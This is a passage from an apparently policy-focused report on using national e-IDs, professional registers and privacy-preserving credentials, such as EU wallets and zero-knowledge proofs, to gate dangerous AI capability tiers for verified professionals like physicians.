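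The government told the public within a week but kept the cards working while engineers prepared an update that moved them to a different kind of key. On the night of 3 November, a few days after the researchers had published their method, it suspended the certificates of all affected cards that holders hadn't yet updated. Holders could update from home or at a police office. So many tried at once that the system struggled, and the government gave priority to people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors. Cards that hadn't been updated by the end of March 2018 lost their certificates permanently. The authorities found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw.

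The recovery went well, for reasons that other countries can copy. Engineers could replace the keys remotely, without printing 750,000 new cards. Many Estonians also had Mobile-ID, which keeps its keys on a phone's SIM card and didn't have the flaw. An AI provider that accepted only the card would have locked out most of its Estonian users overnight.

The two months before the suspension are more troubling for a provider that offers a tier of dangerous capabilities, because a forged signature would have passed every test a website could run. Estonia had good reasons to wait, since people needed their cards for prescriptions and banking and an attack on any one card was expensive. An AI provider guarding help with pathogens might weigh the risk differently, because $40,000 is a lot to spend on reading a stranger's medical records but not much for a group that wants to impersonate a particular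 virologist. A provider would therefore need its own rule for closing a tier when it learns of a flaw, rather than waiting for the state to suspend the e-ID.

The EU wallet will have stricter rules about breaches. If a breach affects a wallet's reliability, the member state must suspend the wallet without undue delay, and must withdraw it if the problem is not fixed within three months. An AI provider could then lose all its users in a country at once, through no fault of their own. The second way of verifying users that the law requires the provider to keep could prevent this.

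### India's Aadhaar and Singapore's Singpass

Aadhaar is the largest identity system in the world. The Unique Identification Authority of India has issued more than 1.4 billion of its 12-digit numbers, some to people who have since died. An applicant gives a name, date of birth, gender and address, along with ten fingerprints, scans of both eyes and a photograph. The authority compares these biometrics with everyone else's, so that in principle nobody can get two numbers.

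To check someone's identity, an approved organisation sends the authority the person's Aadhaar number with a fingerprint, an eye scan, a face image or a one-time code from the person's phone. The authority answers yes or no. In a fuller version of the check, it returns the person's name, address and photograph, with their consent. It can also give each organisation a different token for the same person, so the organisation can recognise a returning user without storing the Aadhaar number. An AI provider could use the token to keep out people it had banned.

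Private companies can't use Aadhaar freely, however. A 2016 law allowed them to use it under contract, but India's Supreme Court struck down that provision in 2018 as too great an intrusion on privacy. The following year, Parliament allowed banks and telecoms companies to use it again, on a voluntary basis. Under rules issued in January 2025, other companies can apply through a government ministry, which must be satisfied that the proposed use serves a public purpose, such as better access to services. An AI provider might win approval on these grounds.

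An AI company could use Aadhaar's offline verification more easily than its online authentication. The holder shares a file or QR code that the Aadhaar authority has digitally signed, and the company checks the signature without querying the central database. This proves that the details are genuine, but to check that the right person is presenting them, the company has to compare the photograph or ask for further evidence. Neither method would show the holder's occupation. An Aadhaar number doesn't prove citizenship either, because foreign residents can get one.

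Singapore has made private-sector use of its e-ID, Singpass, much easier. Singpass has more than 5 million users and covers nearly all citizens and permanent residents aged 15 and over. Most users log in with an app and a fingerprint, face scan or passcode. Hundreds of government agencies and businesses accept it. A related service, Myinfo, lets users send a business verified details from government records, such as an address or income, instead of typing them in.

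A business registered in Singapore can apply to connect to Singpass, and has to justify the data it asks for. An AI company with a Singaporean subsidiary could probably use Singpass now, which makes Singapore one of the more practical places for a trial. In 2014, when accounts needed only a password, the government found that someone might have got into about 1,500 of them. It introduced a second authentication factor the next year.

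### China's real-name rules

Most countries let AI providers choose whether to identify their users, but China largely does not. Under rules on synthetic media that took effect in January 2023, companies whose AI generates text, images, audio or video must verify users' identities and may not let unverified users publish through the service. Companies can verify users by mobile phone number, identity card number or the state's online identity service.

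Most Chinese chatbots identify users by phone number. Carriers must check a customer's identity card before they activate a number, and since 2019 they have also had to scan the customer's face. When a person signs up for a chatbot with a code sent by text message, the authorities can trace the account to an identity card, even though the chatbot company may never have seen the card. This method is cheap and covers almost everyone, but people lend and sell SIM cards, so the person using an account may not be the person who registered the number.

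In July 2025, national rules for the state's online identity service took effect. A person applies through a government app, which reads an identity document and compares it with the person's face. The service then issues a "network number", a string of letters and digits that contains no readable personal details, and a matching certificate. When the person uses these to register with a website, the state sends the website confirmation instead of a name and identity card number. If the check succeeds, the website normally may not demand those details.

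The service is voluntary for users, and the rules encourage but do not require platforms to adopt it. About 6 million people had signed up by May 2025, a small number for China. Supporters stress that private companies will hold less personal data. Chinese legal scholars who criticised the draft rules worried more about the state, which could see where people register and cut someone off from many services at once.

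China comes closest to a general link between state identity and AI use. Chinese providers can use this link now, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their products in mainland China. The link is meant to make users traceable, and everyone who passes the identity check gets much the same chatbot. The rules don't create a separate tier of access for physicians or biologists. A provider could add one on top of the network number, but it would still need a reliable way to verify who is a physician.

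China's experience is also not good evidence that real-name rules prevent dangerous uses of AI. The rules apply alongside censorship, registration of AI models with the authorities and heavy policing of the internet, so even if misuse were very rare, it would be hard to attribute that to the identity check.

### Driving licences in the United States

The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has no national e-ID. Login.gov, the federal government's login service, is for people dealing with public agencies, and a private AI company can't use it to verify its customers' identities. The closest substitute is the mobile driving licence, which individual states issue.

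By late 2025, around 20 US states and Puerto Rico offered a mobile driving licence that federal airport security accepted. Holding one is optional, so even in those states many drivers have only the plastic card. People who don't drive can often get a digital version of a state identity card. Private companies may request these credentials, and an association of motor vehicle agencies distributes the keys needed to check the states' signatures, so a company doesn't have to make a separate arrangement with each state. An AI company could therefore accept mobile licences now, but if it accepted nothing else, it would turn away most Americans.

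Louisiana has used a digital licence to control access to websites. Since January 2023, state law has required pornographic websites to check that visitors are adults, and Pornhub did so through LA Wallet, the state's licence app. The app could confirm a visitor's age without passing on a name. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, later said that the site's traffic from Louisiana had fallen by about 80%, and that people had moved to websites that didn't check ages.

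Aylo was campaigning against such laws and had an interest in saying so, and visitors to a pornographic website have unusual reasons to avoid showing a licence. A security researcher who wants a better model for her work has much more to gain from being verified. But even though the technology worked in Louisiana, most visitors seem to have left for websites that didn't ask for identification. An AI company that asks for a state licence could lose users in the same way, including the ones it most wants to identify, if a competitor offers a similar ability without a check.

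## Professional registers and cards in use

An AI provider can use Singpass or a mobile driving licence to confirm who a user is, but not whether she is a physician. Medical boards and other licensing bodies hold that information. The provider would need to know that the user is the person in the register, what her profession is, what she may do within it, and whether her licence is currently in force.

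Most registers have a public search page. Anyone can type a physician's name into the website of a US state medical board, or of Britain's General Medical Council, and see whether the licence is in force. It is harder to tell what a licence holder may do, because a US physician's licence covers the whole of medicine, while a nurse practitioner's powers vary from state to state. A search page also can't show that the person at the keyboard is the physician, because an impostor can read the same page.

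### The US provider number

Nearly every US clinician who bills an insurer has a National Provider Identifier, a ten-digit number from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme. CMS created the identifiers for billing and publishes them in a searchable register with each clinician's name, practice address, stated specialty and often a state licence number. It warns that having an identifier doesn't prove that someone is licensed.

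A provider number distinguishes clinicians who share a name, but anyone can copy it, so it doesn't prove that the user is the clinician it belongs to. Asking for the licence number as well adds little if the same page shows both. ChatGPT for Clinicians asks for a provider number and a licence, so the outside firm that checks them needs another way to confirm that the applicant is the clinician listed. For example, it could compare the name with a passport or send a code to the practice's published phone number.

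### How a licence unlocks controlled drugs

American doctors already use a licence to prescribe dangerous drugs by computer. Since 2010, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has allowed electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as the opioid oxycodone. To write one, a doctor needs permission from her state and, in most cases, a DEA registration.

According to *The Power of Pharmacy Standards* (2025), an overview from NCPDP, which writes data standards for pharmacies, 1.3 million people prescribed electronically in 2024, and 83.9% of them (about 1.1 million) could do so for controlled drugs. CMS (2026) expects prescribers to send at least 70% of their controlled-drug prescriptions for Medicare patients electronically, with some exceptions.

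The federal rules in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) separate several tasks that an AI company might be tempted to combine in one sign-up form. Suppose Dr Brandt, the infectious-disease physician, joined a small practice in Ohio.

She would begin with identity proofing, in which a federally approved firm checks who she is. Biometric Update's *DEA reopens 2010 rule on e-prescriptions for controlled substances* equates the level of this check with identity level 2 on the later US scale. The firm then issues her login credential through two channels, such as email and post, so that someone who has broken into her email can't get the whole credential. If she worked at a hospital, its credentialing office could do the check instead, comparing her with her government photo ID and confirming that her state licence and DEA registration were current. Hospitals may do this check remotely,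 and DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS)* suggests a live video call. A separate department or an outside firm would then have to issue the credential.

Passing the identity check does not give Dr Brandt the right to prescribe. Her practice must name at least two people to manage access to the software, and one of them must confirm that her state licence and DEA registration are in good standing. One of them enters her permission, and a second, who must hold a DEA registration, approves it with his own two-factor login. A dishonest office manager acting alone therefore can't add a friend to the list of prescribers. In a hospital, two people approve the list, and two others in a separate department put it into effect.

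When Dr Brandt writes a prescription, the software shows her the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the quantity and the directions, with a notice that completing the login will legally sign the prescription. She then supplies two of three things: a password or other secret, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a device separate from the computer. She must do this each time she signs, although she may sign several prescriptions for one patient together. Any alteration after signing cancels the prescription.

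The software logs every signature and every change to permissions, and it must search the log at least once a day for events such as attempted break-ins. The people who manage access have one business day to report a security incident to the DEA. Each month Dr Brandt receives a list of the controlled drugs prescribed in her name, so she can spot any prescriptions she didn't write. An outside auditor or certifier examines the software before anyone uses it for these drugs, and at least every two years after that.

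She also has a strong reason not to share her login. She must keep the device in her sole possession and report its loss within one business day. If she fails to protect the device, the DEA can suspend or revoke her registration, whereas an AI company can only close her account.

OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted parts of this for security work, including strong logins and letting organisations manage their own staff's access. They could also copy the signing step. Before each restricted answer, Dr Brandt would log in again and confirm what she wanted and why. That would limit what a thief could do with an unlocked laptop, and it would leave a record she couldn't easily disown. It would also be irritating, because a research question may take fifty messages and she might have to confirm each one, whereas a patient may need only one prescription.

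Other parts of the system would be harder to copy. A pharmacist, not the doctor, dispenses the drug, and may do so only if the prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. A prescription is also for a fixed quantity and a named patient, whereas Dr Brandt can forward an AI model's answer to anyone.

### What happened to opioid use

Studies of electronic prescribing disagree about its effects, partly because they measure different things.

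*Association of Electronic Prescribing of Controlled Substances With Opioid Prescribing Rates* (Everson, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 2010 to 2018. The national rate of opioid prescriptions fell from 78 per 100 people in 2013 to 53 in 2018, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made electronic prescribing appear to reduce opioid prescriptions. The model adjusted for national trends, constant differences between states, poverty, unemployment and other opioid laws. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of controlled drugs that a state's doctors prescribed electronically was associated with 2.0 more opioid prescriptions per 100 people (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8) and a 0.8% higher total amount of opioids.

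Everson and colleagues suspect that forged and altered prescriptions were only a small part of the total, and that the software made opioids easier to order. This explanation is plausible, but the study compares averages for whole states and can't show what individual doctors did.

The results from New York are more favourable. In March 2016, it became the first state to enforce an electronic prescribing requirement. *Can electronic prescribing mandates reduce opioid-related overdoses?* (Abouk and Powell, 2021) estimated that the requirement reduced overdoses involving natural and semi-synthetic opioids, such as oxycodone, by 22%. It found little evidence of a change in overdoses from illicit opioids, so users don't seem to have switched to heroin in large numbers. ONC's *The Marriage of Technology and Policy*, a US government study, found that New York's prescribers also wrote fewer opioid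 prescriptions for Medicare patients.

Some of the problem may have moved to neighbouring areas. Using county data from 2010 to 2020, Liu and Kyung (2023) found in *The Negative Spillover Effect of Electronic Prescribing for Controlled Substances* that opioid dispensing and opioid deaths rose in counties without a mandate when a neighbouring county came under one. Buyers may have travelled to the counties without one. Switching to a chatbot that doesn't check licences would be much easier than driving to another state.

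None of these studies isolates the effect of the identity check. New York's law had other requirements, and prescribing software can show doctors which drugs a patient has already received. That information may matter more than a secure signature. Everson and colleagues found that electronic prescribing was associated with a larger amount of opioids per person only in states that didn't require doctors to check a database of past prescriptions.

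The studies also can't show how much harm licensing prevents. Doctors needed a licence to prescribe opioids on paper too, so the studies only compare a strong licence check with a weak one. Prescription opioids contributed to about 55% of roughly 400,000 opioid deaths between 1999 and 2017, and if forgery was as rare as Everson and colleagues suspect, licensed doctors wrote most of the prescriptions. Careless prescribing differs from deliberate misuse of an AI model, but it shows that a licence check can work perfectly and still fail to prevent a great deal of harm.

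### Logins for health workers in Europe

Germany, France and England each have a login that gives software information about a health worker's profession or job. The systems differ in who decides that somebody is a doctor and in whether an AI company could use that information.

A German physician applies to her regional medical chamber for an electronic health professional card. The chamber confirms that she is a physician, and an approved private firm makes the card. Well over 100,000 physicians hold one, largely because they need it to sign electronic prescriptions. The signing certificate on the chip contains the holder's name and profession. Anyone who receives a document signed with the card can check on the firm's server whether the certificate is still valid.

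An AI provider could therefore use the card without joining the health system's closed network. It could send Dr Brandt a short statement containing a random number, which she could sign with the card, using a card reader and suitable software. This would prove that she is a physician, though probably not that she specialises in infectious disease. No AI provider appears to have tried it. Another weakness is that the card's status can lag behind a suspension, because a state authority, rather than the chamber, grants and withdraws medical licences. The chamber has to hear about the suspension and then have the firm block the card.

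France's Pro Santé Connect works like a "log in with Google" button. The state's digital health agency runs it. Health professionals log in with a smart card or a phone app, and hundreds of thousands of them have activated the app. The service then gives the website the user's name, register number, profession, specialty and places of work. This data comes from a national register, which professional bodies such as the medical order keep up to date.

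Pro Santé Connect gives an AI provider most of what it would need in one step. Makers of private health software can connect to it after applying to the agency that runs it. A company that sold a clinical assistant to French doctors could probably qualify. One that only wanted to unlock virology in a general chatbot would have a weaker case, because the service exists for health and social care.

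In England, health workers get digital access mainly through their employer. NHS England runs a staff login for the National Health Service that works with a smartcard, a security key or certain other devices. A registration office at the hospital or another local NHS body checks each person's identity and assigns a job role. Roughly a million people have access, including receptionists and surgeons. Private suppliers can connect products to it if they support NHS care.

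A job role shows what a doctor's employer currently trusts her to do, which may be more useful than a licence that covers the whole of medicine. But the role doesn't prove that her General Medical Council registration is in force, and it is no use to doctors who work outside the NHS. Relying on it also makes the hospital responsible for deciding who gets a dangerous AI capability, although the hospital assigned the role to let her open patient records.

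### Officials' cards

Some proposals would also unlock capabilities for government officials. US federal employees and long-term contractors carry a Personal Identity Verification card, introduced by a 2004 presidential directive, and the armed forces have their own version. Several million people hold one. An agency issues the card after an identity check, fingerprinting and a background investigation. The card's chip holds keys for logging in and signing, as Estonia's does, and a private website can in principle check the certificates. If an agency can't recover a former employee's card, the federal standard requires it to have the certificates revoked within 18 hours of notification.

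The card proves that its holder has passed these checks and works for or with an agency, but not what her job is, whether she has a security clearance for a particular subject, or whether she needs a particular tool. An accountant and a biodefence analyst at the same agency carry the same kind of card, so a rule that let every cardholder ask about pathogens would give both of them access. The federal standard leaves decisions about access to whoever runs the building or computer system.

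An AI company could do better by connecting to the agency's own login system and letting the agency name the staff who need the capability. OpenAI already has companies manage access this way for Daybreak Red. The agency would vouch for the analyst's role, and the card would show only that the right person had logged in.

### The EU's rule on professional qualifications

EU law is meant to make professional credentials available beyond health care. Article 45e of the regulation behind the EU wallet, published on EUR-Lex, requires member states to make it possible to check certain facts electronically against official public-sector sources, by the same deadline as for the wallet. Annex VI lists these facts, which include professional qualifications, titles and licences.

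The right to send such a query belongs to qualified trust service providers, firms that a national authority has approved and supervises, so an AI company couldn't send one itself. Dr Brandt would ask one of these firms for a credential showing that she is a physician. The firm would send her identity details and claimed profession to a national access point. Under a 2025 regulation set out in *EUDI Wallet*, the reply may include only whether the claim is verified and which public body is responsible for the record. The firm would then sign the credential and send it to her wallet, and she could show it to the AI provider. A medical board that is a public body may also issue the credential directly, if it meets the same standard of reliability.

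This would connect her identity to her profession through an official source, which a photographed passport and a typed licence number do poorly. It would be less reliable for showing whether her licence is still in force. The state responds when a user asks for a check, but the rules for these checks don't require a medical board to alert the firm if the board later suspends her. Only the firm can revoke a credential it has issued. It must do so if the holder asks, or if it knows the credential is no longer secure or trustworthy. Other grounds for revocation depend on EU and national law and the firm's own policy.

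A careful firm could recheck the register every night. It could also issue credentials that last no more than 24 hours, which are exempt from the revocation duty because they expire so soon. Revocation is permanent, so if a tribunal lifted Dr Brandt's suspension a few days later, she would need a new credential.

No member state appears to offer physicians this service routinely yet. DC4EU, an EU-funded pilot, has worked on credentials for professional qualifications, but most countries' wallets are late. The Commission was still changing the technical standards for the credentials in July 2026, according to *eIDAS*, a summary of the amendment. The duty also won't help in fields with no official register to check, such as most computer security work.

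### Medical software and its intended user

In the US, whether a program counts as a medical device can depend on whether its user is a health professional. Devices may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a company can sell them. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions for exemption.

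The software must not analyse medical images or signals from certain medical equipment. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional and support her judgement without replacing it. She must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers instead meets the definition of a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

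The exemption depends on the user's profession because a trained user can recognise and reject a bad recommendation, while a patient told to double her dose may be unable to judge the advice. This concern is about competence. A tier for dangerous biology is mainly about intent, and medical training doesn't make a physician less likely to misuse a correct answer about viruses.

The exemption also depends on whom the developer intends the software for. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended professional user, which is much less demanding than checking every user's licence. But a licence check is good evidence that a company intends its product for professionals, which may partly explain why a company would check licences for a clinical assistant with no dangerous abilities.

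The FDA defines health professionals broadly, including anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, such as pharmacists, clinical social workers and speech therapists. An AI provider that used this definition for its virology tier would admit many people who have no use for virology.

Some software isn't exempt even when its user is a physician. If Dr Brandt uploaded the genetic sequence of her patient's virus from a sequencing machine and asked which mutations mattered for treatment, the software would probably count as a device, because the guidance treats the analysis of such sequences like the analysis of heart traces. Software for urgent decisions would probably count as a device too, because a doctor in a hurry has little time to review how it reached its recommendation.

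### A doctor suspended on Monday

Suppose Dr Brandt's licensing authority suspends her at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The authority needs time to update its register, the issuer of her card or credential needs time to react, and the AI provider then has to check again. If the register shows the suspension on Tuesday afternoon and the provider checks all its users at 2 a.m. every day, it will find out 41 hours after the decision. If it applies the result only at login, she keeps her access until her session ends.

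The table shows what each kind of check depends on. The times assume that nobody telephones the provider.

| Kind of check | What has to happen first | When the check would catch the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| One licence check at sign-up | Nothing prompts a second check | Possibly never |
| US provider number | CMS deactivates the number, which a suspension may not lead it to do | Possibly never |
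| Nightly search of the public register | The authority publishes the suspension | The following night |
| Credential that lasts seven days | The issuer sees the suspension when it renews the credential | Up to seven days after the register changes |
| Credential with a status service | The issuer learns of the suspension and revokes the credential | The provider's next status query |
| US prescribing software | The practice discovers a reason to withdraw her permission | The day of the discovery |
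| German health professional card | The chamber hears from the state authority and has the card blocked | The next certificate check |
| Pro Santé Connect | The medical order updates the national register | Probably her next login |
| English staff login | Her employer removes her role | Her next login |

The American prescribing rules require a practice to withdraw a doctor's permission in its prescribing software on the date it discovers that her DEA registration has expired or been suspended, that she has lost her login device, or that she has left. The rules set no schedule for checking, and they don't list a suspended state licence separately. A doctor whose state licence was suspended would break the law by continuing to prescribe, but the software might still allow it.

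The National Practitioner Data Bank lists disciplined doctors across the US, but boards have 30 days to report a suspension to it, and only hospitals, licensing boards and certain other bodies may search it. An AI company would instead have to follow the separate registers of dozens of state boards or pay a firm to do so.

A nightly check is inexpensive and would remove most of the delay that an AI provider can control. After many suspensions, such as those for poor record-keeping or drinking at work, another day of access to a virology tier would probably do no harm. The longer delay comes before the suspension, because licensing bodies may investigate a complaint for months and, except in emergencies, the doctor usually keeps her licence until they decide. During that time every check in the table would correctly show that she is licensed, so a provider could detect misuse only from her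 requests to the model.

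## What an identity check reveals about the user

A provider that wants to catch a licensed doctor misusing a model must store her questions and know that they are hers. An identity check therefore creates records as well as restricting access. The issuer, such as a medical board, may learn where a doctor uses her credential. The AI provider may link her name to everything she types. A checking firm such as Persona may hold a picture of her passport and measurements of her face.

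### The issuer, the provider and the checking firm

Issuers can learn the most about users who log in through them. France's Pro Santé Connect, the state login for health workers, takes part in every login, so the agency that runs it can see which websites a doctor uses and when. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Digital identity wallets* (2025) warns that a central login service could profile its users in this way. Even without the conversations, a record of logins could be revealing, since a medical board might wonder why a doctor opens a chatbot's toxicology tier every night.

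A wallet avoids most of this, because the provider can check a credential's signature without contacting the board. A status service, which reports whether a credential is valid, may still learn where Dr Brandt uses hers.

An AI provider sees far more of a person's life than most companies that check identities. Dr Brandt's account may contain a patient's psychiatric history, a draft of an unpublished paper and questions about her own divorce. The provider probably already has her email address and payment card, but a verified name makes the record more useful to a litigant, a blackmailer or the police. Verified users may also have to accept more monitoring than others, as most customers in Anthropic's security programme do.

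A provider could store names in one system and conversations in another, and give the second system only an account number and an access tier. A thief who broke into one system would then get either names or conversations, but not both. The provider could still match names to conversations, however, and a court could order it to.

The firm that checks identities doesn't need to see any conversations, but it collects documents from the customers of many companies. Anthropic uses Persona, which holds the images. Anthropic keeps no copies but can still view the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal.

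### Proving one fact with a passport

Suppose Dr Brandt wants to prove only that she is a physician. If the provider relies on photographed documents, she photographs her passport, which shows her full name, date and place of birth, nationality, passport number, face and signature. She then takes a selfie, and the firm compares the two faces. None of this shows that she is a physician, so she must also give her licence number, which leads to a public register entry and perhaps her workplace.

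A user who signs up for an AI model with her passport discloses about ten facts to prove one. One privacy advantage of this method is that the passport office normally doesn't learn about the sign-up.

### Proving it with a signed credential

Selective disclosure lets a doctor show her profession and withhold her other details. In the common design, the medical board lists facts about her, such as her name, date of birth, licence number and profession. It adds a different random number, called a salt, to each fact and puts the result through a hash function, which turns any text into a code that nobody can reverse. The board then signs the list of codes and sends it to her wallet with the facts and salts.

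When the provider asks for her profession, the wallet sends the word "physician", its salt, all four codes and the board's signature. The provider hashes the word with the salt, then checks that the result matches the fourth code and that the signature covers the whole list. The other three codes don't reveal her name or birthday. If the codes had been made without salts, the provider could find her birthday by hashing every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, until one matched.

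This hides the facts, but the codes and the signature are the same every time she presents the credential, so two websites that compare records can tell that the same person visited both. The board knows which signature it gave to whom, so it can identify her if the provider shares the signature with it. Hoepman (2024), in *Privacy Friendly Digital Identity Wallets?*, calls this approach "lame" for that reason.

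One remedy is for the board to issue a batch of credentials with the same facts but different salts and signatures. The wallet uses each one once and throws it away. Websites then can't match her visits by comparing signatures, but the board still can if it keeps a list of the signatures it issued and the websites cooperate. Batches also cost more to issue, and if the board suspends her, it has to revoke every unused copy.

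Batches are meant to stop a provider from linking a user's visits, which is the less important problem for an AI account. Dr Brandt logs in to the same account each time, so the provider can link her visits anyway, and she may present her credential only at sign-up. Batches don't protect her against the more important risk, which is that the provider and the board compare records or that a thief steals both sets.

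### Proving it without showing the signature

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. A small example with remainders after division by 23 shows how this is possible.

Dr Brandt's phone holds a secret number, 7. The provider has a public number, 13, which is the remainder when 2⁷ (128) is divided by 23. The phone has to prove that it holds the secret number without sending it.

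1. The phone picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2⁵ (32), which is 9.
2. The provider replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The phone works out 5 + 3 × 7 = 26. The remainders of powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it can subtract 22 and send 4.
4. The provider checks that 2⁴ and 9 × 13³ leave the same remainder. Both leave 16, so the proof succeeds.

A phone without the secret could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. The provider learns nothing about the 7, because anyone could produce an equally valid set of numbers by choosing the 3 and the 4 first and working backwards to the 9. The exchange convinces the provider only because the phone had to send the 9 before it received the 3. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits, so nobody can find the secret by trying every possibility.

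For a credential, the wallet uses a longer proof of the same kind to show that it has the board's valid signature on an unexpired physician credential, without revealing the signature. It picks new random numbers for each proof, so two proofs contain nothing that would link them, even if the provider and the board pool their records.

| | Photographed passport | Selective disclosure | Zero-knowledge proof |
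|---|---|---|---|
| What she hands over | The whole passport page, a selfie and a licence number | Her profession, the codes and the signature | Proof that she is a physician |
| Who holds pictures of her | The checking firm | Nobody | Nobody |
| Two websites compare records | They can match her name | They can match the signature, unless she uses a new copy each time | The proofs give them nothing to match |
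| The provider and the board compare records | They can match her name | They can match the signature to her name | The proof gives them nothing to match |

*Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet* (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026) gives rough estimates of the time and data needed to present an anonymous credential. It takes about 10 milliseconds and one kilobyte with signatures designed for zero-knowledge proofs, and about 400 milliseconds and 300 kilobytes with the signatures that issuers and phones use today. Many photographs are larger than 300 kilobytes.

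### The argument over the EU wallet

The 2024 regulation behind the EU wallet seems to require something close to this. After issuing a credential, issuers must not obtain data that would let them track its use unless the user explicitly agrees. Where a service doesn't need to identify the user, the wallet must also enable techniques that ensure unlinkability, meaning that nobody can tell that two uses of a credential came from the same person.

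The European Commission then chose technical standards that support selective disclosure but not unlinkability. A group of cryptographers criticised the design in 2024 and recommended anonymous credentials, which rely on zero-knowledge proofs. According to EDPS, the Commission reportedly held off on adopting them because the technology was immature, poorly suited to current phones and not yet covered by standards. It is still studying these proofs and testing them in an app that checks users' ages. EDPS wanted full privacy protection from the start, even if that delayed the wallet, or at least a design that could add it smoothly later.

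The Commission's point about phones was serious. The wallet must keep its private key in secure hardware so that nobody can copy the credential to another phone, but the secure chips in today's phones support only older signature methods that are awkward to combine with zero-knowledge proofs. Flamini and colleagues now consider this problem solved, using methods that take about a third of a second per presentation. They designed some of these methods, so they may be optimistic, but they agree with the Commission that the standards are unfinished.

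Bormann and Lehmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, distinguish two approaches, new signatures designed for efficient proofs and general-purpose proofs that work with existing signatures. The second would let medical boards keep their current signatures, but the proofs are larger and more complicated. Bormann works for SPRIND, a German federal agency that organised work on wallet prototypes, so interest in these methods isn't limited to outside critics.

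Yivi's *If the European Age Verification app launches today, it will be broken* reports that people already use its wallet's zero-knowledge credentials daily in Dutch healthcare, government and education. Yivi is promoting its own product, and its experience doesn't show that such a wallet could meet the EU's highest assurance level. But the reported use is good evidence that the basic method is mature enough for the public.

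The technical blueprint for the EU's digital identity wallet reached version 3 in July 2026, and Biometric Update's *Conformance framework for EU Digital Identity Wallets arrives with ARF v3.0* forecasts only small changes from now on. Moro (2026) criticises the blueprint for defaulting to formats that fall short of true unlinkability. In September, digital rights groups warned that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026). The first wallets, most of which will miss the December deadline, will therefore probably hide Dr Brandt's address from an AI provider but not the signature that links her to her medical board.

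German critics also worry about how often people will have to use the wallet app, which Germany plans to release in January 2027. Experts at a parliamentary hearing in October warned of over-identification, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Klappt das mit der digitalen Brieftasche?* (2026). When an identity check takes only a few seconds, companies may ask for one where they used to manage without. In *Digitale Identitätengesetz (DIdG)*, a statement for the digital rights group epicenter.works, Lohninger and Zimmermann (2026) found that the German bill lacked essential safeguards and doubted that they could recommend the wallet to the public.

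The EU's rules only partly address this problem. A company must register the data it intends to request, but when the EDPS published its report in December 2025, the rules left each member state to choose whether companies had to show the wallet that list in real time. An AI provider that had registered to ask only for a user's profession might therefore also ask for her name, and the wallet might not warn her. Users who notice an excessive request can report it to a data protection authority.

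### When a specialty gives away a name

Even a perfect proof of someone's attributes can identify them if the attributes are specific enough. Take an imaginary country with 400 districts of equal size and 100,000 physicians, 200 of whom specialise in infectious disease. "Physician" leaves 100,000 candidates, and "infectious-disease physician" leaves 200. If the specialists are scattered at random, about 61% of them are the only one in their district. Giving profession, specialty and district identifies those doctors, because anyone can look up their names in the public register.

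Real specialists cluster in large hospitals, so a city doctor would be better hidden than this and a rural one would stand out more.

Even if a provider doesn't ask for the district, the credential may reveal it. The provider normally has to know who signed the credential to check the signature, and Flamini and colleagues point out that the issuer's identity can reveal a person's citizenship or university. It could also reveal a doctor's region. If a regional board with 5,000 members had issued Dr Brandt's credential, and specialists like her were as common there as elsewhere, she would be one of about ten.

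Flamini and colleagues describe a way to hide which body issued a credential. The provider publishes a list of issuers it trusts, and the wallet proves that one of them signed the credential without revealing which. With up to 64 issuers, the proof is smaller than five kilobytes. Germany has 17 regional medical chambers, so the method could work there if each chamber issued credentials. For groups of more than about 1,000 issuers, such as all EU universities, the researchers propose that a trusted body certify the whole group. Neither method works with the salted codes that the EU wallet uses.

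Providers that want narrow access tiers face a conflict between safety and privacy. Restricting a virology tier to infectious-disease specialists would be safer than opening it to every physician, but it would make each user easier to identify because far fewer people would qualify.

Users can also identify themselves through the many other details they give a chatbot. Dr Brandt might pay by card, upload a letter with her hospital's address or describe a patient whose case was in the local news. The EDPS notes that whether people stay anonymous depends on the wider context.

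### Bans, trails and pseudonyms

Full unlinkability, where the provider can't tell that two requests came from the same person, would be bad for safety. The provider couldn't keep out someone it had banned or notice a harmful request split into innocent-looking parts, and investigators couldn't trace misuse back to a user.

A separate, fixed pseudonym for each service solves part of this. The wallet computes it from a secret on the phone and the name of the service. In the earlier example, suppose the AI provider's name corresponds to the number 2. Dr Brandt's secret is 7, so her pseudonym there is the remainder of 2⁷, which is 13. At a rival whose name corresponds to 3, it is the remainder of 3⁷ (2,187), which is 2. Each provider gets the same number every time she visits, but with full-size numbers the two providers can't tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person. She can prove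 that a pseudonym is hers with the four steps described above, without revealing the secret.

The secret also has to be tied to her credential, or she could invent a new secret after every ban. *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) distinguishes pseudonyms that anyone can derive from their own key from those that only the holder of a particular credential can derive. An AI provider would need the second kind, limited to one per service.

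Adler and colleagues' 2024 proposal for personhood credentials is based on the same idea. A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a person, but a medical board could issue a licence credential with the same kind of pseudonym. A provider would then know that user 13 was a physician whom it had never banned. Adler and Hitzig both listed OpenAI as an affiliation on the paper, although OpenAI's own checks still rely mainly on photographed documents.

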